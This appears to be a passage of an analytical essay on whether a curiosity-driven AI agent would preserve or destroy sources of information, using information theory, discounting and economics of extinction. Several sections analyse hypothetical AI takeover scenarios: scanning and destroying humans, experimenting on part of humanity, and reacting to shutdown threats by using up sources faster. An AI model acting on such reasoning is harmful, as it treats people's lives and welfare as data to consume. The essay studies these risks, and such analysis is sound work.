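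In *Valuing Research Leads*, Rausser and Small (1999) objected that nobody searches at random. Biologists know that plants have evolved many chemical defences because they cannot flee, and one company found an anticoagulant after screening the venom of only 70 snake species. Rausser and Small concluded that the best places to search could be worth enough to cover the cost of conserving them. They valued western Ecuador at $9,177 a hectare.

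When Costello and Ward repeated the calculation with a random search order, the figure fell only from $9,177 to $8,836. Most of the gap between $21 and $9,177 came from other assumptions. The number of possible substitutes, for example, mattered far more than the search order. Rausser and Small counted only the 39,605 plant species in the threatened regions, which raises the probability that all the others fail from 5% to 62%.

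Later events also suggest that substitutes are common. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, Simpson recalls that the drug company Merck gave away its Costa Rican samples in 2011, 20 years after contracting to acquire them. He adds that researchers who find a promising natural compound routinely have to check whether it is already known.

A second plant that makes caffeine is more useful to a knowledge-seeking agent than to a drug company, because the agent would still want to know how that plant makes it and whether the two plants evolved the ability separately. The agent can do without a species only to the extent that it could predict what studying the species would teach it. Weitzman's comparison of species to libraries fits this agent better than the comparison to a lottery with one prize.

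Species can also be worth more together than apart. Simpson (2002), in *Definitions of Biodiversity and Measures of Its Value*, shows that each extra species adds less value in a search for one product, but not necessarily when value depends on many species at once. He mentions the return of wolves to Yellowstone, which affects both their prey and competing predators. An agent that lost the wolves would also lose the chance to observe those effects.

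### Scans and records

A record of past observations cannot take the place of a living source, because an ideal agent has already learned everything the record contains. A scan that captures the source's present state in detail is more dangerous to the original. It replaces the original completely if, for every later observation,

H(observation, given the scan) = H(observation, given the scan and the true hypothesis)

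The equation means that once the agent has the scan, only noise remains unpredictable. The agent then has no reason to keep the original, because the flow from it is zero. The scan needs to record only what bears on the agent's hypotheses. If the agent cares only about the pitch of cranes' calls and has measured exactly both the species average and one crane's deviation from it, it has no reason to keep that crane.

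Alexander expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they are inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI that values its own history might preserve human brains in amber or store the arrangement of people's atoms in a digital file, neither of which would require anyone to be alive.

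The natural reply is that no scan could be complete enough. Sayre (2017) argues that people cannot archive or copy living species as they can texts, even by sequencing their genes, and that a species may be more like a manuscript than a printed book. A crane's genome does not contain the migration route the bird learned from its parents. A scan of the whole bird might, but it would show the bird at only one moment.

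A scan of a person on Monday leaves out Tuesday's conversations. If those conversations follow from the state of the people and their surroundings, an agent with good enough scans and unlimited computing power can work them out. If they depend partly on chance, and the agent models them that way, the chance part has no value to an information-seeking agent. The agent still has a reason to observe the living person if the scan missed something or if its theory of how people change is wrong.

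But a theory of how people change is mostly about what people have in common, so the agent could test it on a few living people and apply it to everyone else's scans, which would supply the information specific to each person. The agent might then have little to learn from most of humanity, even if its hypotheses described each person in detail.

Doubts about its scans would give the agent a reason to delay discarding the originals. If it saw a 1% chance that its scan of a person had missed 50 nats of information, keeping the original would be worth about 0.5 nats. The person would be safe only while the agent had doubts and no better use for the resources.

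### What a simulation can teach

An ideal agent learns nothing by simulating a source from what it already believes, so such a simulation cannot replace a source it has not scanned. Suppose the agent at the pond, still unsure whether frogs live there, simulates a night. It chooses one of its two hypotheses with the probabilities it currently assigns them, then generates a call or silence according to that hypothesis. The simulation produces a call with probability 1/4 whether or not the real pond has frogs, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. A real call would have given it 0.693 nats of information.

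This is an example of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a simulation depends on the world only through data the agent already has, it cannot contain more information about the world than those data do:

I(world; simulation) ≤ I(world; data)

Here I is mutual information. The inequality also covers simulations based on scans. An ideal agent can learn something new from a scan, but it learns nothing further from running the simulation. This supports the preservationist, because an agent that destroys what it does not yet understand cannot recover the missing knowledge by simulation.

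*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* describes simulation as "sterile" and gives the example of a program that plays chess against itself, which only discovers the implications of what it already knows. This is correct for an ideal agent, since the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position.

Real machines cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of example to reach the opposite conclusion. The program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and became better than any human. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, although its strategies fill megabytes of memory. The paper therefore proposes another measure, epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

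Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a row of black or white cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The simplest family has 256 possible rules, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. The models soon learned all there was to learn under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, because the rule produces complicated patterns that are partly predictable. All three rules are equally short, so a simple program can give a limited observer a great deal to learn or hardly anything.

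This weakens the case for keeping the original. A limited agent with a good simulation of human society could go on learning from it long after an ideal agent would have learned everything it contained. However, the agent would be learning what its own model implies, and if the model were wrong, only the original could correct it, not more computing.

### Irreducibility and chaos

*AI Needs Us?* relies on the claim that human society is computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can predict what it will do without working through every step. The claim still allows a simulation that works through every step, and it doesn't constrain an ideal agent, which has unlimited computing power. A limited agent may have a practical reason to keep people, because simulating them could take more power than the roughly 100 watts that each human body uses.

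A commenter on the essay objected that calculating the digits of pi also takes endless computing, so by the same reasoning an AI would turn people into computers that calculate pi. The author replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. Epiplexity gives a better answer. Finzi and colleagues prove that numbers from a good pseudorandom generator look almost completely random to an observer with limited computing power and contain almost no structure it could learn. The digits of pi seem to be similar. Human society is full of patterns, so an agent with limited computing power could learn far more from it.

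Even an irreducible system can be predictable in outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of the same 256 automata into blocks and found simpler rules for the blocks' behaviour in 240 cases. For rule 146, which looks almost random, they treated a block of three cells as black only if all three were one particular colour. A very simple rule then predicted the blocks exactly. They found no simpler rule for the other 16 automata, including rule 30, on which the language models had failed.

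The results are less impressive for rule 110, the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. One of the simpler descriptions they found for it is predictable only because every block becomes the same after one step. Still, simpler descriptions can be useful, as they are for gases, where anyone can measure a room's temperature without following individual molecules. *Prediction* (2010) notes that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet physics can make approximate predictions about such systems.

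*AI Needs Us?* anticipates this objection and answers that a coarse model of the economy could miss a small invention or cultural change with large effects. This is a good answer if the agent wants to know about particular inventions, but an agent that only wants to know how often inventions transform economies can treat each one as a chance event and study the statistics.

The same distinction between knowing about a kind and knowing about an individual applies to chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow until a simulation no longer matches the original. A simulated person would soon diverge from the real one and live a life that such a person might have lived. That may be enough to learn about people in general, but it cannot show what happened to a particular person. Chaos therefore gives an agent a reason to preserve individuals only if the agent wants to know about those individuals.

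Another commenter suggested that an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations but could do without them afterwards. The essay's author doubted that this calibration could ever succeed. The commenter replied that even a working simulation would have to be checked against the original. Occasional checks might need only a small human population, though.

### The condition of the source

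An agent that keeps a source need not leave it unharmed. Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post that plenty of scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison. It might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens, or dissect a few thousand to learn the basic principles.

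*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* replies that interference contaminates the data. When a reader asked whether the AI might learn more from an enslaved or redesigned humanity, the author compared studying such a humanity to training a language model on text that other language models wrote.

The comparison only partly supports the reply, because machine-written text is a problem for a developer who mistakes it for human writing. A knowledge-seeking agent knows what it has done, and its hypotheses predict observations given its own actions, so it need not confuse a crane it has handled with a wild one. But it cannot learn from the handled crane how a wild one behaves. The agent therefore loses information about undisturbed behaviour by interfering, but this is only part of what it wants to know.

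It also gives the agent information it could never get by watching. Suppose half of all cranes dance a lot in spring, and 80% of these raise a chick, compared with 20% of the others. The agent thinks two explanations are equally likely. Either dancing helps cranes breed, or good health makes them both dance and breed. Both explanations predict exactly the same pattern among undisturbed cranes, so the agent could watch them forever without learning which is right.

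If the agent stops a randomly chosen crane from dancing, the predictions differ. The chance of a chick is 20% if dancing helps, but 50% if health is responsible, because the agent has not changed the crane's health. The outcome provides 0.051 nats of information on average, while watching provides none. Interventions reveal causes because they break the link between an event and its usual causes.

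The agent would not want to interfere with every crane, though. Suppose it also wonders whether undisturbed cranes call at dawn on half of all days or on 80% of them, and that handling a crane disrupts its routine. Observing one undisturbed crane on one morning is worth 0.051 nats as well, all of it about this second question. If the agent has two cranes and can make one observation of each, its choices are:

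| What the agent does | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Stops both cranes from dancing | 0.097 nats |
| Leaves both undisturbed | 0.097 nats |
| Stops one and leaves the other undisturbed | 0.101 nats |

The mixture is best because the agent learns less from a second observation on the same question than from the first. With thousands of cranes, the agent would divide them between the two groups according to what it still wanted to know. If the agent studied people this way, the contamination argument would protect those in the undisturbed group, but the agent could subject everyone else to whatever experiments it expected to learn the most from, because pain doesn't affect how it values an experiment.

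Experimenting on one group could still leave the agent with no undisturbed sample, because nobody would behave as before if they heard that an AI was experimenting on their neighbours. The agent could avoid this by experimenting less, or by keeping the groups from learning about each other. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets where real people lived under artificial skies, which would let an AI run many experiments at once without one affecting another.

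People in an undisturbed group would not necessarily be well off either. If the agent wanted to know how human societies cope with epidemics when nobody intervenes, handing out a cure would contaminate the data, just as spreading the disease would.

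## Discounting and the agent's time horizon

The preservation argument requires the agent to give substantial weight to the distant future. How much weight is enough depends on the source. The simplest case is a source that yields information at a constant rate. Few real sources do, because an agent usually learns less as it goes on, but assuming a constant rate separates the effect of time from the effect of learning.

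### A source with a constant flow

Suppose a source yields g at every step, destroying it yields D whenever the agent chooses to do so, and its site has no other use. Let K be the value of keeping the source for good. After one step of watching, the agent faces exactly the same prospects as before, so K is one flow plus the discounted value of K itself:

K = g + γK, which gives K = g/(1 − γ)

Keeping the source for good is therefore better than destroying it now if

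g/(1 − γ) > D

With a constant flow, the agent could also watch for n steps and then destroy the source, which is worth K + γⁿ(D − K). If K is larger than D, the second term is a loss that shrinks as n grows, so the agent does best never to destroy the source. If K is smaller than D, the second term is a gain that is largest when n is zero, so the agent does best to destroy the source immediately.

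If the source yields 1 bit per step and destroying it yields 50 bits at once, the two options have equal discounted value when the discount factor γ is 0.98. The agent keeps the source if γ is higher and destroys it if γ is lower.

Whether a discount factor of 0.98 makes the agent patient depends on the length of a time step. If a step is a year, the agent gives information 34 years away about half the weight of immediate information. If a step is a day, it gives information a year away only 0.06% of the weight of immediate information.

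### The effective horizon

An agent with geometric discounting, in which each step has γ times the weight of the one before, never stops caring about the future entirely. But most of the weight falls on a limited number of steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call this number the effective horizon. To find it, choose a small share ε of the total weight to ignore, then count the steps until no more than that share remains. The weight left after k steps is γᵏ of the total, so

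effective horizon = ln ε ÷ ln γ, rounded up

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, this is 298.07, so 95% of the weight falls within 299 steps.

| Discount factor | Value of keeping a source of 1 bit per step | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 bits | 29 |
| 0.98 | 50 bits | 149 |
| 0.99 | 100 bits | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 bits | 2,995 |

At γ = 0.99, a source that lasts forever is worth 100 bits and one that lasts 299 steps is worth 95. The agent would therefore value a species that will survive for a million years only slightly more than one that will die out at step 300.

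Geometric discounting gives the agent the same effective horizon at every age. Lattimore and Hutter think designers should also be free to choose a horizon that grows, since people generally become less short-sighted as they get older. Power discounting makes the horizon grow by giving step t of the agent's life a weight of t raised to a negative power, such as 1/t². With 1/t², the 95% horizon is about 19 times the agent's age, according to a formula that Leike lists.

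With these weights, an agent of age t values a constant flow of g at about (t + ½)g. It would destroy the source to gain 50 bits if it found the source at step 20, but would preserve it if the discovery came at step 50 or later. Such an agent therefore poses the greatest risk to what it studies when it is young.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results only to discount sequences that decay faster than a geometric one, which excludes agents that use power discounting.

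### Agents with an end date

An agent with a fixed lifetime, like the one in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), weights every step of that lifetime equally.

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent of this kind has 1,000 steps left and gains one bit from each step it watches the source, or 50 bits from the step on which it destroys it. If it destroys the source now, it gets only those 50 bits. If it keeps the source to the end, it gets 1,000. It does best by watching for 999 steps and destroying the source on the last one, which gives it 1,049 bits. If the agent had more steps left, it would still destroy the source, but later.

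Even a small one-time yield can lead an agent with a fixed lifetime to destroy the source. On the last step, the agent compares that yield, D, with the information from a single ordinary observation, so 2 bits would be enough to make destruction the better choice. Adding a discount factor doesn't protect the source, because the choice on the last step is the same. The source is safe only if destroying it reveals no more than one ordinary observation would.

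The knowledge-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* values only how much it will know at one moment, a fixed number of steps ahead, and that moment moves forward with every step it takes. Ring and Orseau measure knowledge by the total prior probability of the possible environments the agent has ruled out, but the effect of the moving horizon is easier to see if knowledge is measured in bits.

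Suppose the agent can make ten observations before its time horizon. Its best plan is to watch the source nine times and destroy it on the tenth step, which yields 59 bits. But the horizon moves one step later after each observation, so the agent always has ten observations ahead of it and never reaches the step at which it plans to destroy the source.

This protection fails if the agent has only one chance to destroy the source. Watching the source is then worth 10 bits and destroying it is worth 50, so the agent destroys it. An agent with geometric discounting and γ = 0.99 would leave the source intact in the same situation, because it values the intact source at 100 bits.

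### Plans the agent does not keep

An agent whose plans change merely because time has passed is time-inconsistent. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but who, 30 days later, choose $100 that day over $110 the next.

They prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the relative weights of future steps never change. If step 11 has 99% of the weight of step 10 today, it must still have 99% when step 10 arrives. A fixed lifetime meets this condition because all the remaining steps always count equally. Power discounting also meets it because each step's weight depends on its date. If the weights depend only on how far away a step is, only geometric discounting meets the condition.

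Hyperbolic discounting, which some researchers use to model human impatience, does not. In one version, information k steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + k)². Suppose a source yields 1 bit per step, destroying it would yield 5 bits, and the only drill that could destroy it will arrive in ten steps. The agent compares the two courses from step 10 onwards:

| When the agent compares them | Leaving the source intact | Using the drill at step 10 |
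|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the drill arrives | 0.095 bits | 0.041 bits |
| When the drill arrives | 1.64 bits | 5 bits |

The agent plans to preserve the source but destroys it as soon as it can, even though it has learned nothing in the meantime that makes the source less valuable. From ten steps away, steps 10 and 11 have similar weights, so a long flow of information outweighs a single large yield. Once the drill is there, the present step has four times the weight of the next, so the agent takes the large yield.

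*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation that produced time-inconsistency. At each step, a reward-seeking agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step course that ended in a reward of 1,000. Agents with geometric discounting took the small rewards when the discount factor γ was 0.4 or less and followed the long course when it was 0.6 or more. Over 200 steps, the short-sighted agents collected 792 and the far-sighted ones 33,000.

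At one setting, the agent with hyperbolic discounting planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then begin the long course. It never began the long course and ended with a total reward of 792. A knowledge-seeker that discounted in the same way could keep putting off a long study in favor of something it could learn immediately.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows it is time-inconsistent should treat its future selves as opponents in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. The agent waiting for the drill would then see that its plan is worthless, because its later self will use the drill. It would give up as much as 0.054 bits now, the difference between the two courses in the first row of the table, to have the drill disabled before it arrives.

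With the same foresight, Ring and Orseau's agent would destroy the source. If it realizes that it will postpone forever, it expects only 10 bits from waiting and takes the 50 bits instead. It waits only if it expects one of its next nine selves to destroy the source, so the source cannot survive beyond the tenth step. Without this foresight, the agent preserved the source only because it misjudged its own future behaviour.

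Small imperfections in an agent's discounting matter less. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent loses little from being inconsistent if its weights change only slightly from step to step, so rounding errors in γ cannot do much harm. Cutting off a time-consistent plan at a fixed depth also does little harm if the depth is large enough.

### Why a knowledge-seeker would discount

A bit that the agent learns 1,000 steps from now is as much information as a bit it learns today. Early knowledge can help the agent choose better observations later, but the value recursion already includes this benefit in the later gains. An agent that cares only about how much it learns therefore has no obvious reason to be impatient.

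One reason to discount is to keep totals finite so that the agent can rank its options. Without discounting, a constant flow adds up to an infinite total. The agent would turn down any finite one-time yield in favor of such a flow, but it would also value watching two such sources no more than watching one. Any γ below 1 solves this problem, even one very close to 1, so the need for finite totals doesn't explain why γ should be low enough to endanger a source.

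The other reason for discounting is risk. Sun and colleagues, and Lattimore and Hutter, interpret γ as the agent's chance of surviving each step. Under this interpretation, the agent values every bit equally, however late it arrives, but may not survive to receive it. With γ at 0.98, it expects to make 50 observations before it has to stop, so it is indifferent between getting 1 bit from each of them and getting 50 bits immediately.

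Lattimore and Hutter note that an explicit discount function is then unnecessary, because the agent's model of its environment can include the danger. So designers can't make an agent patient just by setting γ to 1. If it believes it has a 2% chance of being switched off at each step, it will choose as though γ were 0.98.

Threatening such an agent therefore endangers whatever it studies. If the chance of shutdown rises to 10% per step, keeping the source is worth only 10 bits. An announced shutdown date gives the agent a fixed lifetime and a reason to destroy the source on its last day. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make a knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous", but an agent can be timid about its own safety and still hurry to use up a source.

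Uncertainty about the danger has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent thinks its chance of being forced to leave at each step is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. It would expect to make 10 observations in the first case and 1,000 in the second, an average of 505. If it were certain that the chance was 5.05%, the average of the two, it would expect to make only about 20. Only the certain agent would destroy the source for 50 bits. The uncertain agent also becomes more patient the longer it survives, because its survival is evidence that the chance is 0.1%.

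### Sources that may perish anyway

The source can be at risk as well as the agent. If it has a probability p of perishing by itself after each step, and the agent learns nothing from its end, then the value of keeping it is

K = g/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99, a source that yields 1 bit per step is worth 100 bits if it is in no danger, about 50 if it has a 1% risk of being lost at each step, and about 34 if the risk is 2%. If killing a whale yielded 50 bits, the agent would spare a healthy whale but kill one that had a 2% chance of dying at each step.

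This assumes that the agent can't study the body of a whale that dies naturally. If a natural death would also give it 50 bits at the next step, watching a whale with a 2% risk of dying is worth 67 bits, and the agent doesn't kill it. More generally, if the agent can learn as much from a source that perishes naturally as from one it destroys, p doesn't affect the choice, and the condition for preserving the source is again g/(1 − γ) > D. Killing the whale early only gets the agent the same information sooner. The agent is mainly a danger to a declining source when it couldn't learn as much after the source perished naturally, as when a dead whale would sink out of reach.

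An agent may also be able to reduce the risk. At γ = 0.99, curing the whale of a disease that gives it a 1% chance of dying at each step would raise the whale's value from 50 bits to 100. The agent would give up to 50 bits of other information to cure it, provided the cure didn't interfere with what the agent wanted to observe.

### Rival observers

An agent that wants to keep a source must also consider the risk that a rival will destroy it. Suppose two agents with γ = 0.99 are watching the same source, which yields 1 bit per step to each of them. Whoever destroys it gets 50 bits, and the other gets nothing more. If each trusts the other not to destroy the source, both prefer to keep it, because it is worth 100 bits to each. But if one agent thinks there is more than about a 1% chance at each step that the other will destroy the source, keeping it is worth less than 50 bits to that agent,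 so it destroys the source first.

If each agent is certain that the other is about to act, they will race. Suppose each has an even chance of getting the 50 bits when both try at once. Trying then yields 25 bits on average, while holding back yields at most the 1 bit from a last observation. Two agents can therefore destroy a source that both would rather have kept, even though neither has misjudged its value.

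Economists see a similar problem in high-seas fisheries, where nobody owns the fish and a boat that leaves them in the water may only be leaving them for others. Ownership can help. *The economics of species extinction*, by Fraser, Roberts and Brock, gives the example of the vicuña, a relative of the llama that hunters almost wiped out. The vicuña recovered after local communities gained the right to shear the live animals and sell their valuable wool.

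Knowledge-seekers have another remedy that fishing crews lack, because they can copy information without using it up. If each could rely on the other to share everything it learned from destroying the source, neither would have a reason to destroy it first, since it would learn the same things either way. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, though, because an agent that values only its own knowledge gains nothing by sharing after it has destroyed the source.

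### When extinction maximizes profit

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even the sole owner of a species can maximize discounted profit by hunting it to extinction. His best-known example was the blue whale. According to the summary in Cropper's (1988) *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, extinction is optimal when profit is proportional to the number of animals caught, the discount rate is above the species' maximum growth rate, and catching the last animals is still profitable.

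Suppose an owner has 1,000 whales, which increase by 5% a year, and makes the same profit on each whale caught. The owner can catch the increase, 50 whales a year, forever. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth as much as catching 500 whales today, so catching all 1,000 at once is worth twice as much. At 4%, the income from the yearly catch is worth as much as catching 1,250 whales today, so the owner keeps the herd.

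Clark's condition uses the maximum growth rate because a population's growth rate varies with its size. In the simplest models, a small population grows fastest in proportion to its numbers, since each animal has more food and space. If the discount rate exceeds that maximum, every whale, down to the last, is worth more to the owner as cash than as breeding stock.

The inequality for a constant flow has the same form. Dividing both sides by D and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

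g/D > 1 − γ

The left side is the source's yield per step as a share of its one-time yield, much like the herd's growth rate. It is 2% for the source that gives 1 bit per step and has a one-time yield of 50 bits. The right side corresponds to the discount rate.

The whale owner makes money only by catching whales, so the herd's growth rate limits how many can be caught without shrinking it. A knowledge-seeking agent, however, can learn from a whale without killing it, so slow breeding does not endanger a species in the same way. An impatient agent most endangers the species it can learn about only slowly while they are alive but could learn a great deal about by killing them.

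Cropper also found that the discount rate matters less when each additional animal caught in a year adds less benefit than the one before. Even if the discount rate is above the maximum growth rate, a large population may survive because the owner gains little by catching it all quickly. But if the species can't recover below some minimum number, and the population is only slightly above it, extinction can be the most profitable choice even at a low discount rate, because the population would take too long to grow large enough to be worth keeping.

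A knowledge-seeker faces the same problem with a source that will become informative only later. Suppose a young forest will give the agent no information for 70 steps and then 1 bit per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the forest is worth 49.5 bits now, about half the value of a mature forest, so the agent would destroy it to gain 50 bits immediately.

In practice, hunting alone may rarely drive a species extinct. Fraser and colleagues report that many researchers doubt it does, because the last animals become so hard to find that hunting them is no longer worthwhile. They cite a study which concluded that government bounties were unlikely to have caused the extinction of the thylacine, a marsupial predator of Tasmania. The difficulty of finding the last animals could also protect a scattered species from a knowledge-seeking agent that was killing specimens for study, but it wouldn't protect a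 single manuscript or the only lake of its kind, which the agent could destroy in one act.

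## How much there is to learn from one source

An agent learns less from most things the longer it watches them. A source that yields a constant flow of information g is worth g/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient (as γ approaches 1). If the flow falls over time, patience may hardly affect the source's value, because there is little left to learn in the distant future.

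### An upper limit on learning

An agent can work out in advance the most it should expect a source to teach it. The information gain from a series of observations is the average of ln(posterior ÷ prior), with the posterior as weights, so

expected total gain = E[Σ posterior × ln posterior] − E[Σ posterior × ln prior]

Here E is the average over everything the agent might observe. The first expectation is minus the expected entropy of the posterior. In the second, only the weights depend on the observations, and Sun and colleagues show that the posterior, averaged in this way, equals the prior. The second expectation is therefore minus the entropy of the prior, and subtracting it gives

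expected total gain = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)]

If the agent can list its hypotheses one by one, entropy is never negative, so the agent can't expect to remove more uncertainty in total than the H(prior) it starts with. Discounting only lowers the total, so the limit holds for every γ.

At the pond, where the agent thinks frogs and no frogs equally likely, the limit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The agent expects to gain 0.689 nats from the first ten nights and 0.004 from all later nights.

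The limit can also be very high. A million equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of only 13.8 nats, but 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, each evenly balanced, have an entropy of 693 nats. An agent with a detailed theory of a rainforest might need longer than its lifetime to get near the limit. So a finite limit shows that the flow must eventually fall towards zero, but not how soon.

### Priors with infinite entropy

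A prior over infinitely many hypotheses can have infinite entropy, even though its probabilities add up to 1. Orseau and colleagues allow for such priors and focus on Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ if the shortest program for it is k bits long.

The entropy can become infinite if, for example, the total probability of all the hypotheses with k-bit programs falls in proportion to 1/k². These totals have a finite sum. But each hypothesis with a k-bit program adds its probability times k bits to the entropy, so together these hypotheses add an amount proportional to k/k², or 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

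Leike lists discounting and a prior with finite entropy as two ways to keep the agent's expected total finite. Cohen and colleagues use the second for their agent Inq, changing the prior from 2⁻ᵏ to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ⁽¹⁺ᵋ⁾, where ε is any positive number. This gives slightly less probability to complicated hypotheses, which is enough to make the entropy finite.

Inq explores less when it expects to learn less. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, its chance of exploring falls to zero, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn.

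The proof covers every computable environment, including those that never return to an earlier state. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, whose conversation with a person never returns to an earlier state. So a source can run out of information even if it never repeats itself. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and a person might remain informative for longer than the agent lasts.

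### What patience adds

There is no limit to how much the agent can learn from the coin of unknown bias, because the bias can be any number from 0 to 1 and the agent can always measure it more precisely. But each flip adds less than the one before. The first adds 0.193 nats and the second 0.137, and a formula in Sun and colleagues gives 0.106 for the third, 0.042 for the tenth and 0.005 for the hundredth. Later flips add about 1/(2t) nats, where t is the flip's number.

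The discounted total is 1.7 nats at γ = 0.99 and 6.2 nats at γ = 0.999999. If the t-th flip yielded exactly 1/(2t) nats, the total would be about −½ ln(1 − γ), which is 2.3 nats and 6.9 nats for the same values of γ. The true totals are about 0.7 nats lower because the early flips yield less than 1/(2t).

The table compares the coin with three other sources. All four yield 0.193 nats at the first step and differ only in how fast the flow falls.

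| How the flow changes | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Value at γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at every step | 0.38 nats | 0.39 nats | 0.39 nats |
| Falls like the coin's, roughly as 1/t | 1.7 nats | 3.9 nats | 6.2 nats |
| Falls as 1/√t | 3.2 nats | 34 nats | 342 nats |
| Stays constant | 19 nats | 1,931 nats | 193,147 nats |

The agent's expected lifetime rises from 100 steps in the first column to a million in the last. This makes the constant source 10,000 times as valuable, but the coin less than four times as valuable. Each tenfold increase in expected lifetime adds only about 1.15 nats to the value of a coin.

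The coin also loses value as the agent studies it. After 100 flips at γ = 0.99, all future flips together are worth 0.29 nats. An agent that had good reason to keep the coin at the start may have little reason by then, so destroying it can become attractive after learning has slowed.

### Three growth classes

*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) sorts sources by how much there is to learn from them. It uses predictive information, which is how much a stretch of past observations reveals about everything the source will do later. For the coin, this equals what the agent has learned about the bias.

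Predictive information can stay finite as the stretch gets longer, or it can grow as a logarithm or a power law. In a power law, it grows in proportion to the length raised to some power between 0 and 1. The coin is in the logarithmic class. A flow that falls as 1/√t is in the power-law class because its total grows as √t.

Bialek and colleagues illustrated the classes with three simulated chains of a billion spins, which are like tiny magnets that point up or down. In the first chain, a fixed force linked each spin to its neighbours. In the second, the strength of this force was redrawn at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, strengths were redrawn just as often, but distant spins also affected one another, and this effect tended to weaken the farther apart they were.

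They then measured how unpredictable blocks of spins were. In all three chains, the unpredictability grew in proportion to the length of the block. When they subtracted this proportional part, the remainder was constant for the first chain, but grew logarithmically for the second and as a power law for the third.

This is because what an observer could learn from a longer block differs between the chains. In the first chain, only the latest spin helps to predict the next. In the second, more spins give a better estimate of one unknown strength. In the third, more spins also reveal weaker and more distant links, so there is always another strength to estimate.

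If a source's statistics never change, predictive information must grow more slowly than the time spent watching, so the average amount learned per step about the future falls towards zero in every class. After a million flips of the unknown coin, an agent has seen about 500,000 nats of noise and learned 6.5 nats about the bias.

Bialek and colleagues also show that observations of such a source reveal exactly as much about its past as about its future. An agent that studied a species only to learn about its origins would face the same diminishing returns, as long as the species' statistics did not change.

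### From mechanisms to societies

A clock with a known design and a few possible settings belongs in the finite class, because an agent has nothing left to learn once it identifies the setting. A species belongs in the logarithmic class if the agent describes it with a fixed set of numbers, such as its average lifespan and number of young. In this class, the total information grows in proportion to how many numbers there are to learn. With 20 unknown numbers, the flow of information eventually falls to about 10/t nats per step, which is 20 times the coin's flow but declines at the same 1/t rate.

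Language seems to be in the power-law class. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* cites Claude Shannon's experiment, in which human readers predicted English text, and later analyses of large collections of writing. In both, the part of the unpredictability that reflects learnable structure grows as a power law with the length of the text. Readers can learn grammar and common words quickly, but a longer text also reveals rarer words and connections between more distant passages.

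A power law is a reasonable guess for people and societies, since people produce language, but Bialek and colleagues do not classify either. A source with a huge but finite number of unknowns would be hard to tell apart from one in the power-law class. Bialek and colleagues suggest that many real learning problems have so many unknowns that the logarithmic stage is out of reach in practice.

The preservation argument would be considerably stronger if the flow followed a power law. In the table, a flow that falls as 1/√t becomes about 100 times as valuable when the agent's expected lifetime grows 10,000-fold. A patient agent would have a strong reason to keep such a source, though a far weaker one than if the flow were constant.

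A source could also give a constant flow of information if the agent wanted to know every event in the source's history, whether or not this helped to predict the next one. For example, an agent's hypotheses might be complete lists of future coin flips, all equally likely. Each flip rules out half the remaining lists and gives the agent 0.693 nats, forever. An agent that thought of human history in the same way, as one of endlessly many equally likely scripts, would never run out of things to learn from it.

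But this agent would find a fair coin just as inexhaustible, so its interest in history would give people no special protection. Its prior would also have infinite entropy. A finite-entropy prior like Inq's gives more weight to simpler accounts of the coin, including the one that the flips are pure chance. An agent with such a prior cannot expect to keep learning from the coin forever.

### Sources that keep producing new structure

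The growth classes describe sources whose statistics stay the same, but species evolve and societies invent things. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for a given observer if its products are novel and learnable. The products are novel if later ones become harder and harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, and learnable if studying more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict.

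An open-ended source must be both learnable and novel. A fair coin is not learnable, since studying it doesn't improve anyone's predictions. A coin of unknown bias is learnable but not novel, since its thousandth flip is no harder to predict than its tenth. A culture that keeps developing new styles of music, each building on the last, could be both.

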